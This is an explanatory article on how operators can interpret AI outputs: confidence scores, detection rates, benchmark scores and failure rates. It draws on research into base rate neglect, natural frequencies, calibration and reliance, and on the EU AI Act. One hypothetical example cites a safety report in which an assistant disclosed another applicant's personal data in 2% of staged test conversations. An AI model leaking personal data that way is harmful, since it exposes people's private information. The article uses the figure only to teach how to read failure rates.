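# Teaching People to Interpret Probabilistic and Uncertain Outputs from AI Systems

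## The numbers AI systems give and what operators must do with them

Many AI systems attach a number to their output, and the companies that sell them supply others, such as how many real cases a detector catches, how a model scored on a test, or how often it misbehaved in another. An operator is someone who must act on these numbers by accepting, rejecting, checking or escalating a system's output, or by approving its use. Radiologists, content moderators and purchasing managers can all be operators. Teaching them to read these numbers draws on two bodies of research. Psychologists have studied for decades how patients and doctors understand risks and test results, and in newer experiments, researchers give people an AI adviser and record when they follow it.

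Operators who ignore the numbers risk treating all of a model's predictions alike. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that people who do this will rely on the model too much where it is wrong and too little where it is right.

### Four numbers in one day

A hypothetical caseworker in a public benefits office asks an AI assistant one morning whether an applicant qualifies for housing support and gets an answer marked "80% confident". Before lunch, a fraud detector flags another application. The detector's supplier advertises that it catches 80% of fraudulent applications. In the afternoon, she has to comment on a purchasing file for a new assistant that scored 80% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers). Her last document of the day is a safety report on the new assistant, which disclosed another applicant's personal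 data in 2% of test conversations.

Three of the four numbers are 80%, and they have almost nothing to do with each other.

| Number | What it is a percentage of | Decision that hangs on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score, 80% | Answers the assistant gives at that score (80 in 100 should be right) | Use this answer or check it first |
| Detection rate behind an alert, 80% | Fraudulent applications, including those nobody ever notices | Investigate, dismiss or escalate this application |
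| Benchmark score, 80% | Questions in the benchmark | Buy the assistant or not, and for which tasks |
| Failure rate, 2% | Conversations that the testers staged | Approve the assistant, refuse it, or add safeguards |

The first row describes what a confidence score ought to be, but a system may compute something else. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) explains that for some simple statistical models, the score is the probability that the model's own formula gives for the chosen category. For a random forest, which is a large set of small decision trees, it can be the share of trees that voted for that category, so "80%" may mean that 80 of 100 trees agreed. Large language models have no settled method. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, mention two promising ones. One uses the likelihood the model assigns to the words of its answer, and the other draws several answers to the same question.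 None of these figures can be read as a share of correct answers until someone has compared scores with outcomes.

The detector's 80% has a different problem. The caseworker wants to know how likely the alert on her desk is to be real, and the 80% doesn't measure that.

### The basic terms

Answering her question takes three numbers. If 10 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, the *base rate*, which is how common fraud is among all applications, flagged or not, is 1%. If the detector flags 8 of those 10, its *detection rate* (also called sensitivity) is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 honest applications, its *false alarm rate* is 10%. That makes 107 alerts, of which 8 are real, so the *predictive value*, the share of alerts that are real, is about 7%.

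*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures in a well-known example about breast cancer screening. The 7% surprises most people, including physicians who report the detection rate instead. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how rare the condition is. The count above uses *natural frequencies*, which are counts from one imagined group that the reader splits step by step. Researchers have proposed this format as a remedy for base rate neglect.

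No supplier can state a system's predictive value in advance, because it depends on the base rate among the office's own applications. The office has to find out that rate, and the AI system can make this harder. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people sort fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue fever with the help of two models, one of them trained on data with far too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for participants to follow advice they should have followed, and the skew and their own base rate neglect reinforced each other. The study was small and its participants were laypeople, but an operator who sees mostly the cases a system flags could similarly form a false idea of what is common.

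A *reference class* is the set of cases that a percentage is calculated from. If the testers spent every conversation trying to extract personal data, the safety report's 2% is a share of attacks, and the share among ordinary conversations could be far lower. *Numeracy* is skill in understanding and using numbers, including percentages and chances. It lets the caseworker work out that 2% of 500 conversations a week is 10, but she also needs to know the reference class to judge whether the 2% applies to her conversations.

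*Calibration* is how closely an AI system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If an assistant gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, it is overconfident. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An underconfident system would waste the doctor's time on cases it had right, and an overconfident one would act on unreliable predictions.

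*Discrimination* is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its calibration. If 1% of the applications an office receives are fraudulent, a model that labels every application "1% likely to be fraudulent" is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives no reason to look at one application before another. A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50% is no better than a coin toss, and 100% is perfect separation. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often fix calibration by relabelling the scores, whereas improving discrimination usually means changing the model.

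Their experiment shows how much discrimination helps the person who decides. They recruited 110 people to watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours had the most dots. Participants then saw an AI's answer with its confidence score and could change their own answer. For four of the five groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, and only the discrimination of its confidence scores differed between them.

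| AI accuracy | Discrimination (50% = none) | People's accuracy after advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 50% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

The last row is relevant to the purchasing file. That AI was the least accurate of the five, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have ranked it last, yet people did as well with it as with any other. However, participants saw the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, so they had ample opportunity to learn how reliable the scores were. A caseworker may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, or may never find out.

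The last basic term, *appropriate reliance*, means following the AI where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by asking for a judgement before the advice and another after it, then looking only at cases where the first judgement and the advice differ. When the two match, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose that in 20 cases the caseworker was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and she kept her answer in 15, so she relied correctly on herself 75% of the time. In 10 other cases she was wrong at first and the assistant was right, and she switched to its answer in 6, so she relied correctly on the assistant 60% of the time.

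A weakness of this definition is that it judges a decision by its outcome, which the operator cannot see when deciding. If she accepts an answer that had a 95% chance of being right and it turns out wrong, she counts as over-reliant, though she chose well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue for comparing her choice with what a rational decision-maker would have chosen given the same information. This is a fairer way to judge a single decision. Counting cases by outcome is still useful over many decisions, as long as nobody treats every counted case as a mistake.

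### Three things that teaching may aim at

A course can aim to teach operators to understand the number, to tell good outputs from bad, or to decide well. The caseworker understands the number if she can explain that 80% is the share of frauds the detector catches. She can tell good outputs from bad if she spots the wrong answers. She decides well if her acceptances, checks and escalations lead to the best results that her information allows. The evidence suggests that operators can learn one of these skills without gaining the next.

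Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. For each, they calculated how far participants fell short of the rational decision-maker and split the shortfall in two: the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as good as they were. They followed it slightly too often, but nearly all of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A course that taught them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped them very little.

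The second experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, shows that people can estimate a probability reasonably well and still not turn it into a sensible choice. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. With the AI's help, their probabilities were more accurate than those of unaided people, but their yes-or-no predictions were not. No fixed rule connected their probabilities to their predictions.

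In the third, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever kind of explanation they saw. To decide well, they only needed to know that their own judgement added little, not how to tell good advice from bad.

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they use AI outputs. In a task described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, then an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose after they saw the prediction and did not rise further after the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the prediction (3.66, then 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result, in which longer explanations made users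 more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately either. So if trainees report feeling more confident on a feedback form, that is not evidence that a course has worked.

People may also see a number but not use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of cooperative question answering, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

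Li and Steyvers derive a simple rule for using an AI's confidence score when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The operator should take the AI's answer when answers at that score are right more often than she is, and otherwise keep her own. If she is right in 70% of such cases, she should switch at the score where the AI is also right 70% of the time, which a badly calibrated system may display as 90%. One weakness of the rule is that she has to know her own accuracy. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites, those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. In a benefits office, the two kinds of mistake are also unequal in harm, since refusing support to a family that qualifies does a different kind of harm from paying one that does not.

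Almost all of this research used novices, including 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The other two involved people who knew the field or regularly used AI. By their count, seven studies found that attempts to improve reliance helped, five found that they did harm, and six found no clear effect. The logical case for separating the three aims looks solid, but it is much less certain how large the gaps are among trained professionals.

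### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes the correct interpretation of high-risk systems' outputs a legal matter. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording. In the Act, "operator" means providers, deployers, importers and similar parties, not the person at the screen.

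Article 14 requires the provider (the system's developer) to supply the system to the deployer (the organisation that uses it) in a form that enables human overseers "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on output automatically), and disregard or override the output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They concern the product, and the article includes no test of whether overseers actually interpret the output correctly. The closest provision to a training duty is in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

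Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where applicable, they must also help deployers interpret the output. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15, which repeats the duty to declare accuracy, mentions the base rate or the predictive value. A provider could apparently comply by reporting a detection rate and a false alarm rate, leaving the caseworker to work out the 7% herself.

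Article 4 sets a broader duty on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. It originally required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced this with measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and added that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. The old wording already required only best efforts, so the change is smaller than it may sound, but it removed the phrase "sufficient level", the only part of the article that gave anyone a reason to measure what staff had learned.

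The European Union published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, like the caseworker's, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

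## How the format of a number changes what people understand

Most people get it wrong when they try to work out a predictive value from percentages, as the caseworker may have to. More people succeed when they receive the same facts as counts, in the natural frequency format. Psychologists have spent three decades measuring this effect, disputing its cause and looking for conditions in which it disappears. They have mostly studied medical tests and everyday problems rather than AI outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI alert.

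### One medical test in two formats

Suppose a clinic tests people for a virus, and 1% of them have it. The test flags 80% of infected people and 9.6% of uninfected people. A patient tests positive, and her doctor wants to know how likely she is to be infected.

The standard method is Bayes' rule, a formula that combines a base rate with new evidence. Here it divides the share of people who are both infected and flagged by the share of people the test flags altogether:

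(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 = 0.078, or about 8%

The same facts can be given as counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the virus. The test flags 8 of those 10 and 95 of the other 990. Of the 103 people it flags, 8 are infected.

| Step | With percentages | With counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people without the virus | 100% − 1% = 99% | No step needed |
| Infected and flagged | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 8, already stated |
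| Uninfected and flagged | 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% | 95, already stated |
| All flagged people | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Predictive value | 0.8 ÷ 10.3 = 7.8% | 8 ÷ 103 = 7.8% |

Using counts removes a subtraction and two multiplications, and the remaining calculation uses whole numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) make this comparison in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* and add that a reader who has the counts can safely ignore the base rate. A detection rate of 80% is the same whether a virus is rare or common, so a reader given percentages has to account separately for how rare it is. The count of 8 already reflects that rarity, because only 10 people had the virus.

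This works only if all the counts come from one group whose make-up nobody has fixed in advance. Suppose the manufacturer tried the test on 100 infected and 100 uninfected volunteers. The test would flag 80 of the infected people and about 10 of the others, and a reader who divided 80 by 90 would conclude that a person who tests positive has an 89% chance of being infected. The counts are real, but they don't show how rare the virus is, because the manufacturer decided how many infected people to include. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) add in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that "1 of 10" is not a natural frequency on its own and has meaning only beside the other counts from the same sample. People who write teaching materials can easily miss this and rewrite a percentage as "80 out of 100", which looks like a natural frequency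 but saves the reader no steps.

### How much the counts help

To test whether the shorter calculation helps people, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions. Some versions stated the usual three facts (base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate). Others stated only how many people test positive and how many both test positive and have the disease. An answer counted as correct only if it was within a percentage point of the correct value and the student's written working showed a valid method.

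Experienced professionals have the same trouble with percentages. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 24 physicians, some of them heads of department, used percentages to estimate the chance of colon cancer after a positive test for hidden blood in the stool. The correct answer was about 5%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians answered the same question using counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that, over four diagnostic tasks, physicians given counts answered correctly 46% of the time.

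In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015) gave 259 business students and 181 executives seven minutes to solve two problems on topics such as defective supplies or tax audits.

The largest summary is McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), which covers 35 articles and 226 estimates of performance (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*). The last row below shows its averages, as reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

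| Participants | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salzburg students, three facts | 16% | 46% |
| Salzburg students, two facts | 28% | 50% |
| Physicians, colon cancer test | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Business students and executives | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Meta-analysis, average | 4% | 24% |

Reviews report the Salzburg experiment's results differently. Cui and colleagues, for example, give 48% versus 22%, the result of averaging the first two rows.

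Counts helped in every row, but the share of people who succeed with them varies widely, and the average across studies is only half of what the original experiment found. A course designer who expects half of a class to read counts correctly without teaching is probably too optimistic. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), an earlier version of McDowell and Jacobs's analysis, found that the advantage of counts shrank when both formats came with a picture or when the problem stated two facts instead of three. Both changes also help people reading percentages, so counts add less.

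Describing a group of people instead of one person does not by itself make percentages easier to reason with. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared "the probability that a woman has breast cancer is 1%" with "1% of women have breast cancer", using 15 students who solved 72 problems each. Out of 1,080 answers, they found 66 correct solutions with the first wording and 60 with the second. Both wordings require the same multiplications, because the percentages in the second still refer to separate groups.

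Teaching people a simple correction can make their answers worse. People who misread a medical test often report the detection rate, which is far too high. But in the managers' business problems, where base rates ran from 20% to 60%, 58% of the answers to the percentage versions were too low. In one problem, supplier A delivers 30% of a company's materials and supplier B the rest, and 15% of A's items and 10% of B's are defective. Of 1,000 items, 115 are defective and 45 of those come from A, so the chance that a defective item came from A is 39%, much higher than the 15% someone might report. A rule such as "the true figure is lower than you think" would have made the managers' answers worse. Their answers were off by an average of 19 percentage points with percentages, and still by 15 with counts.

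### Why three quarters still fail

Counts make the problem much easier, but 76% of people still get it wrong when it is given in counts. To find out why, Weber and colleagues examined the written working of 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers. Each student got one problem in percentages and one in counts, and could answer in either format.

Almost half of the students who received counts (49%) turned them back into probabilities and then did the long calculation. Only 18% of those who received percentages went the other way. The format they calculated in mattered far more than the one they had received:

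| Received | Calculated with | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues explain this as a mental set, in which a well-practised method stops people from noticing an easier one. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and formulas, and textbooks use counts less and less as pupils get older. The researchers also suspect that students see counts as not quite proper mathematics, and so avoid them even when they notice the easier method. They cannot distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

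The students chose how to calculate, so those who chose counts may have been better at mathematics. One piece of evidence against this is that students training for the most academic type of German school used counts about as often as the others (32% and 35%), although they solved more of the problems (50% and 21%). The neutral question may also have encouraged conversion, since most experiments ask for an answer in the form "__ out of __", which steers people towards counts.

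Conversion explains only part of the failure. Of the students who received counts and used them, 39% still answered incorrectly, so even if nobody had converted, the success rate would have risen from 36% to about 61% at best. Wording explains some of the rest. With counts, 51% of students solved a problem about needle marks and heroin addiction, but only 22% solved one about drunk drivers and accidents, whose question was harder to follow. The simplest lesson for anyone who writes a report or an exercise is to use a short question that asks for the answer in the same format as the facts.

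### Two explanations for the effect

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that evolution gave people a way of reasoning suited to counts rather than percentages, a view known as the ecological rationality account. Percentages became common only in the 19th century, whereas people and other animals have always learned by meeting cases one at a time. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people in her life, 10 of them with a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the two tallies, 8 and 95, to estimate the chance of disease.

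The rival explanation, the nested-sets account, is that counts help because they show which group lies inside which. Johnson and Tubau, in *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*, call it the most widely held view. The groups are easiest to see in a table like the one that Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, give for these numbers:

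| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The doctor's question is only about the top row. Someone who sees that the 8 are among the 103 has nearly solved the problem. If this account is right, other ways of making the groups visible should also help.

Both accounts predict that people do better with counts than with percentages, so the main result doesn't show which is right. Results from the two-fact problems used in Salzburg suggest that counts help in some way beyond showing the nested groups. The percentage version states that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% both test positive and have cancer. This shows the nested groups without using counts, and it raised the success rate from 16% to 28%, as the nested-sets account predicts. But when the same two facts were given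 as counts, the success rate was 50%. Awkward decimals probably explain little of that gap, because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer even if the student had not done the final division.

If counts help because they draw on an evolved, automatic ability, they should help nearly everyone, but if people have to work out which group lies inside which, as the nested-sets account holds, the benefit should depend on effort and skill. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, found that differences in how people think predicted who solved the problems, which supports the nested-sets account. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that counts helped mainly people who were good with numbers, and noted that evolution shapes species rather than individuals.

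Defenders of the evolutionary account have two replies. The first is an experiment by Brase, described by Chapman and Liu, which posed problems in an ambiguous format such as "6 chances out of 100". Most participants read this as the probability of a single event, but a sizeable minority read it as a count of cases, and that minority was right more often. Everyone had read the same words about the same groups, so the visibility of the groups can't easily explain the difference. For the second reply, Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, point out that people have an evolved ability for language and still find a college physics textbook hard to read, so failure on a difficult written problem doesn't show that the underlying ability is missing. This is a fair point, but it also weakens their own case, because it implies that success on written problems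 is weak evidence for an evolved ability.

On balance, the nested-sets account better explains why counts help some people and not others, and the evolutionary account remains hard to test. Teachers should use counts instead of percentages whichever account is right. But if the nested-sets account is right, learners also need practice in saying which group each number refers to.

### When counts mislead or stop helping

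*Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2016) made the sharpest criticism. In 2009, Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger had reported that about half of a sample of the general public, including older people and people with weak numeracy, made correct estimates from counts. Pighin and colleagues noticed that this study had accepted any answer below 5% as correct. In one of its problems, 15 of 10,000 tested cases had Down's syndrome, and the test flagged 12 of those 15 and 799 of the others. The chance that a flagged case had Down's syndrome was therefore 12 out of 811, or about 1.5%, but someone who merely repeated the base rate, "15 out of 10,000", would also have been marked correct.

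They repeated the study with 160 Americans recruited online and scored the answers in more than one way. Under the loose rule, about 60% were right with counts and about 15% with percentages, much as before. When they required the exact answer, 2% were right with counts and none with percentages. Accepting answers within a tenth of the correct value raised the figure for counts to no more than 7%. One defence of the loose rule is that a patient may only need to know that her risk is small. But a right answer under that rule doesn't show that she understood the test, and 28% of those who read counts had just given the base rate.

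Their second experiment shows that this error can be harmful. A more accurate test flagged 25 cases, and 15 were real, so a positive result meant a 60% chance of Down's syndrome. Only 20% of the people who read counts put the chance above half, compared with 71% of those who read percentages. The most common answer among those who read counts was again the base rate, which made a probable diagnosis look very unlikely.

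The 71% is less impressive than it looks because the most common mistake in that group, subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate, gives nearly 100% for this test. That answer is on the correct side of 50%, but the same method would badly mislead people about a rare condition and a weaker test. Exact answers were rare in both groups, at 16% with counts and 6% with percentages. The experiment does establish that the two formats lead to different mistakes. Readers of percentages tend to report something close to the detection rate, while readers of counts tend to divide by everyone tested instead of everyone flagged. Chapman and Liu saw the second mistake in their car problem, where a common wrong answer was "55 out of 10,000" instead of 55 out of 555. An exercise on counts should therefore make learners write down the total number of flagged cases first.

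McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer defended natural frequencies against the criticism in a 2018 comment. The dispute is mainly about how well the general public does. The evidence that students and doctors do better with counts than with percentages doesn't depend on the loose rule.

People's numeracy limits how much a change of format helps them. Chapman and Liu gave about 340 American college students one problem in each format, then split them at the median score on a standard 11-question numeracy test. One type of question was which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is the biggest risk.

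| | More numerate: medical problem | More numerate: car problem | Less numerate: medical problem | Less numerate: car problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentages | 1% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Counts | 27% | 31% | 7% | 10% |

The less numerate students did improve, but nine in ten of them still failed. In other research, by contrast, clearer formats mostly help people who are weak with numbers. Chapman and Liu suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ. In one of those studies, people only had to understand the number of nurses per 100 patients to choose well between hospitals. In a test problem, people must understand three figures and then calculate a fourth.

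Counts may help less when people have other things to keep in mind. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2020) had 124 students solve two Bayesian reasoning problems, some of them while remembering a string of letters. Students did better with counts than with percentages when they had no letters to remember or only had to recognise the letters afterwards. When they had to recall the letters, they did about equally well with both formats. In a separate experiment, counts clearly helped students with a large working memory but not those with a small one. The samples were small and the problems few, but the finding is plausible because counts reduce the mental work without eliminating it.

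An operator who is poor at arithmetic, or who reads alerts between phone calls, is unlikely to benefit much from being able in principle to calculate the chance of infection from a test result. It would be safer for someone else to calculate it in advance and print "8 of every 103 people with this result are infected" next to the test result.

### Two tests in a row

Doctors often follow a positive test with a second one, and counts lose their advantage at that point. After the first test, 8 infected and 95 uninfected people have tested positive. To apply the test again, the reader has to convert "8 out of 10" back into 80% and "95 out of 990" into 9.6%, then multiply. About 6 of the 8 infected people and 9 of the 95 uninfected people test positive again, so about 6 of the 15 people who test positive twice are infected.

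Odds make this easier. They compare the number of people who have the virus with the number who don't, so a base rate of 10 in 1,000 becomes odds of 10 to 990. A positive result multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For this test it is 80% ÷ 9.6%, or roughly 8. One positive result gives odds of 80 to 990, and a second gives 640 to 990. As a probability, that is 640 out of 1,630, or 39%, which matches 6 out of 15 except for rounding. Both methods assume that the second test makes its mistakes independently of the first. If a harmless condition triggers a false alarm every time, repeating the test adds much less.

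*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared likelihood ratios with natural frequencies using these same numbers. The participants were 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz. Each student used both formats, in random order, to calculate the predictive value after one positive test and after two.

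| | Natural frequencies | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct after one test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct after two tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with odds than with counts on the two-test problem, although nine in ten students given odds still failed it. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with counts, only 12 went on to solve the two-test problem, compared with 29 of the 71 who solved the one-test problem with odds. The usual mistake with counts was to give the same answer after two positive tests as after one. With odds, many students had trouble with the second number and wrote, for example, "80/920".

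Students found the odds format harder to understand, but they judged the same test to be more accurate when they saw it in that format, apparently because "the chance increases eightfold" sounds better than "95 false alarms". Among students who had met similar problems before, odds brought no advantage on the double test. Schulz and colleagues think that learning only the method of counts may make people less flexible, and they recommend teaching both methods.

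In an earlier experiment, counts did help people interpret a sequence of tests. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues gave 64 medical students four harder problems, and with two tests in a row, 38% were right with counts and 6% with percentages. But their problem supplied the counts for the second test. Of the 80 women with cancer who had a positive mammogram, 76 also had a positive ultrasound, as did 38 of the 950 without cancer, so the student only had to add 76 and 38. Schulz and colleagues left readers to work out the second test's counts themselves. Counts therefore work for a sequence of tests when someone has already worked them out for every test. Odds are better for readers who must update the figure themselves, so they could also help with repeated AI alerts. Very long sequences have too many counts to write out. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues calculate that a tree for ten yes-or-no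 tests would end in 2,048 separate counts.

### Diagrams

This research often uses two kinds of diagram, icon arrays and tree diagrams. An icon array shows each member of the group as a small figure. For the clinic's example, it would have 1,000 figures, with 103 marked as flagged and 8 of those coloured as infected. A tree diagram starts with the 1,000 people at the top, splits them into 10 infected and 990 uninfected, and then splits each branch into flagged and not flagged.

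Icon arrays produce some of the best results. In the experiments that Cui and colleagues review, Brase found that people solved more problems with icon arrays than with overlapping circles, roulette wheels or no picture. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler found that icon arrays also beat the unit square, which shows each group as an area. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that most fourth-graders, and most children with dyscalculia (a specific difficulty with numbers), solved at least half of their problems with icon arrays. Binder and colleagues found that physicians drew conclusions faster with a tree diagram than with text alone, and that tree diagrams showing counts gave the best combination of speed and accuracy.

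Khan and colleagues, however, saw no significant improvement when they added diagrams to the breast cancer problem, even though 89% of participants said they had used them. Some participants found the diagrams confusing, and others doubted their credibility. Sirota and colleagues varied how much a picture looked like real people and found that this made no difference. Several researchers report that diagrams mainly help people who are already good at reading graphs or numbers. Chapman and Liu found the same limit for counts.

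Letting people handle physical representations of the cases can help. In an experiment by Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues, participants who had more opportunity to move playing cards representing the cases scored 77%, while those with less scored 52%. However, Mosca and colleagues found that interactive features on a screen sometimes made performance worse.

People given a diagram don't always use the numbers in it. Weber and colleagues gave all their students a tree or asked them to draw one, and several students wrote probabilities on the branches of a tree that already showed counts. Given such mixed results, an icon array seems a sensible default for a single test, as long as the teacher checks that learners can point to the group the question is about.

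### Percentages that leave something out

Some formats mislead people before they do any arithmetic. Relative risk measures how much a risk has changed compared with what it was, and absolute risk measures how large it is. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier et al., 2007) describes a 1995 warning by British authorities that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The doubling was an increase from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate England and Wales had 13,000 additional abortions the following year.

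"Twice the risk" was true, but it left out the starting risk. A review of experiments by Akl and colleagues (2011) for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that people see a benefit as larger and more persuasive when they read it as a relative reduction. If a new version of the clinic's test halved the false alarms, its maker could advertise "50% fewer false alarms". For every 1,000 people tested, the number of healthy people flagged would fall from 95 to about 48, and the predictive value would rise from 8% to only about 14%. A reader needs these figures to decide whether the new test is worth its price.

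A percentage can leave out its reference class, meaning what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked passers-by in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose this reading. In the four European cities, people judged it the least appropriate of three options. Their first choice was that it would rain for 30% of the day, and their second was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

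These people had heard forecasts for years and could presumably tell that 30% is less than 50%, but they didn't know what the 30% was a percentage of. They couldn't have worked that out from numeracy or experience of the weather. The forecaster could have told them in a few words, such as "it rains on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow".

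## Working out how many alerts are real and when to act

An operator can work out the predictive value of an AI alert in the same way as for the clinic's virus test, then decide whether it is high enough to act on. The hard parts are usually finding the base rate and estimating how serious mistakes would be, and the alert shows neither.

The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the group. It should consist of the cases the detector will actually check, such as 10,000 essays from one university's courses.
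2. Find the base rate in that group, or at least the lowest and highest plausible values.
3. Split the group into real and harmless cases. Apply the detection rate to the real ones and the false alarm rate to the harmless ones.
4. Add up all the flags and divide the real ones by the total. This is the predictive value.
5. Compare the predictive value with the costs of acting needlessly and of missing a real case.

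### A flagged essay

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, then applies it to 10,000 essays at two base rates.

| | 1% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written essays | 100 | 5,000 |
| AI-written and flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Human-written essays | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Human-written and flagged | 495 | 250 |
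| All flags | 590 | 5,000 |
| Predictive value | 16% | 95% |

Both columns use the same detector. In the second, the predictive value happens to equal the detection rate, so a learner who practises only on evenly split groups could conclude that the two are always equal. Exercises should therefore include rare cases from the start.

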